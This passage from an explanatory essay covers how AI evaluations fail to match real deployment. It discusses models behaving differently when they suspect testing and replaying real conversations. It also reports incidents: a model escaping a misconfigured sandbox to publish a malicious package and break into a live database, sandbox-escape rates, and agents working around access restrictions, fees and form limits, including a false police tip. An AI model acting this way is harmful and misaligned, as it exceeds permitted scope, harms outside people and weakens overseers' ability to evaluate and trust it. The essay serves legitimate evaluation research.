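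A famous scenario may also become less informative over time. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in one set of 2025 tests. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Rates could fall because a model behaves better or because it recognises the scenario, perhaps from published descriptions.

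Small details can also make a model think it is in a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic acknowledges that some of the messages a language model writes for simulated people in its tests may read as model-written. In one simulation, a model believed the year was 2025, so it took a date in August 2026 as a sign of fakery. A correct clock on a real server could lead it to the same conclusion. Anthropic also suspects that its models may tend to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training tasks use simulated websites and applications.

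### When a model is more or less suspicious

Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that suspicion. Longterm Wiki reports an experiment that used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. However, the vector might have impaired the model's judgement in some other way. Comparing it with vectors of the same size that leave awareness unchanged would help to rule this out.

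In other tests, models behave worse when they think nothing around them is real. The most detailed evidence comes from one of the 2026 break-ins. Mythos 5 was attempting a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must hack into a system and retrieve hidden data. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, and the model soon found credentials that got it online.

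Mythos 5 had read that a user at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software, so the model published a malicious package there under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

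Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation. To test how well the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but the original model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real in its reasoning. The difference must come from the context in which the model read them.

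Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and varied the evidence it saw. With the evidence unchanged, in about 11% of reruns the model wrote that the target might be real. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificate information, raised this to 88%. Yet the model continued with actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. When a line in a tool result stated that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

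A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A tester who gives the reminder just before the critical step may therefore overestimate how well it works during a long task.

These reruns are also outside edits. In reruns that lasted several turns, another model made up the tool results, and the unchanged part of the record already contained doubtful behaviour that the tested model might have continued. Anthropic therefore also ran new simulations from scratch, two of which are shown in the table. In the first, a capture-the-flag task could be solved only by going outside its stated scope, and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the second, a model doing software or data work could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

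| Model | Took a severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Tried to get out of the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the capture-the-flag runs where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated 76% of the time. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only after expressing a belief that the environment was simulated. Their environments were in fact simulated, and Anthropic can't tell how often they would do the same in the real world.

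A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks being in a test implies. If it expects someone to judge its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks no real person can be hurt, it has less reason to hold back. If so, a tester can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate, because the test could make the rate too low in one scenario and too high in another.

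The capture-the-flag results also contradict the impression from tests before release, when Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. None of those tests combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a security task that could not be solved within its scope. That combination is a context in the sense used for Life, and because the tests left it out, they missed the largest difference between the models.

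A scenario can also fail to elicit behaviour that a model is capable of. Anthropic built a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of its eight production models carried out the attack in this simulation. A version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after training that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks, so the simulation could detect a model prone to attacking. The production models might still have attacked in the more complicated real setting.

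### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many signs of staging by using real conversations. A developer cuts off a recorded conversation before one of the assistant's replies and has the new model write that reply instead. Graders then check the new replies for misbehaviour. The user's messages are all real, and the testers change only the model, partway through the conversation.

OpenAI published results from such *production evaluations* in December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, awareness rates were far lower than in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests. The evaluations also uncovered "calculator hacking", a behaviour caused by a bug in GPT-5.1's training. Ivanov instead uses a set of alignment tests called LURE, and reports having made them indistinguishable from production data.

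OpenAI developed its approach further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The paper argues that traditional tests remain crucial for finding out how a model responds under stress in rare situations, but that replaying real traffic is a better way to discover how a model will misbehave in use and how often. A handwritten test suite may be too narrow to include the requests that cause trouble.

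Replayed conversations contain each type of request as often as it occurs in real use, just as recorded traffic reflects real driving conditions. If a harmful reply appears in 20 of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, the estimated rate is 1 in 5,000, and researchers don't have to guess how common each type of request is. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and also looked for new kinds of misalignment. It ran retrospective studies on several GPT-5-series reasoning models. For a model already in use, researchers can compare the forecast with what the model later did.

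Replays can miss rare failures. If 100,000 replays contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. The sample may also not represent all users. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data, with identifying information removed, and someone planning a crime may be less likely to give that permission.

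A replay matches the world only until the new model does something the old one did not. Suppose a user asked for help with a trip, the old model asked for the dates, and the user replied "12 to 15 May". If the new model asks about the budget instead, that reply no longer makes sense. The tester can stop after the new model's first reply, but this misses any failure that takes several turns to develop. Or a second language model can play the user from then on, but the test then again includes invented messages, which the new model might recognise as invented.

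Agents diverge from the record even sooner, because their actions change the world. If the recorded agent looked up a flight and the new one searches for a hotel, the record doesn't contain the result. The tester has to invent it or run the search on live systems, where prices and availability have changed since. The record may also begin with decisions the new model would not have made, as an invented history may.

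This affected Anthropic's replays of the break-ins with newer models. Opus 5 refused in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, but it almost never refused at a decision point in another model's record. In the capture-the-flag simulations, where Opus 5 acted from the start, it took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs. Anthropic warns that replays don't reliably predict how a model would act in a history it produced itself. This limitation should matter less for a chatbot's single reply than for an agent that has made hundreds of choices.

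People also change how they use a product when the model improves. Users who never asked the old model to manage their bank accounts might ask the new one, and no recorded conversation would show what happens then.

### When the agent's world is larger than the tester's

Mythos 5's break-in was one of four during security exercises built by the same outside company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and that company. In another exercise, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It realised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An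 early version of Opus 4.6 lost access to its target, tried to abandon the task but had no way to, and ended up attacking outside systems.

The reader of Krakovna and Kumar's post observed that one can always enlarge a world on paper to include whatever disturbs it. Here, the agent's world really was larger than the testers described. They described a small network of simulated machines, so a reply from a security company's scanner would have been an intervention from outside. But the agent's actual world included the internet, and the reply followed from the agent's own actions under the internet's ordinary rules, which made it an embedded event that the testers had wrongly ruled out. In Life, one can prove that nothing crosses an intact ring of self-forcing patches. There is no such proof for a sandbox, so someone has to check the settings that determine whether it is closed.

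Most perturbations disturb the agent, but this mistake also caused the test to disturb people who had not agreed to take part in it. The false statement about internet access encouraged Mythos 5 to treat reality as a simulation, which is the reverse of the error that an illusory attack produces.

Knowing about the connection doesn't solve the problem by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a capture-the-flag test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access in these tests.

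### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder incidents, some of which did not involve a security exercise. Anthropic groups them into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the model's web-reading tool. Some of the incidents involved the websites of US federal, state or local agencies.

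Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, landed on a police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

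Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The testers knew that the page was real, but they had missed an action that was harmless on most web forms and harmful on this one.

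In other cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server. Mythos 5, helping an Anthropic researcher with statistics, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

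The usual definition of robustness doesn't consider how a persistent agent reaches its goal. An agent that breaks into a server after a tool becomes unavailable may still reach its goal, and a benchmark that only compares success rates with and without tool faults would count this as a success. The goal therefore has to include limits on how the agent may reach it, and some tasks should have no permitted solution, so that stopping is the correct result. Anthropic has since added tasks of this kind to its pre-release tests.

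After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. This protects outsiders but removes the most realistic setting for testing a web-using agent. Simulated websites have to replace real ones, and the agent may recognise that they are simulated.

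### What incident reports leave out

Incidents happen in the real world, so their realism is not in question, but they are poor evidence of how often failures occur. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The four break-ins involved seven runs, but dividing seven by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because most of the scanned runs gave the model no comparable opportunity to cause harm.

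The rate in the UK test comes from a known number of runs, 43, but the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The result also applies only to one model on a hacking task without the usual safeguards.

An incident also has no control group. The internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed down only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was weak evidence of good judgement. Such reruns partly substitute for a control group, but they have the same weaknesses as other edited transcripts.

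The people affected by an incident may not notice it. Fortune reported that none of the organisations in the three break-ins disclosed in July had detected them before Anthropic made contact. The public therefore depends largely on what developers look for and choose to publish. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

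The explanations can also change. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. In the October report, it withheld the organisations' names and some technical details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the omissions prevent outsiders from checking much of the account. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.
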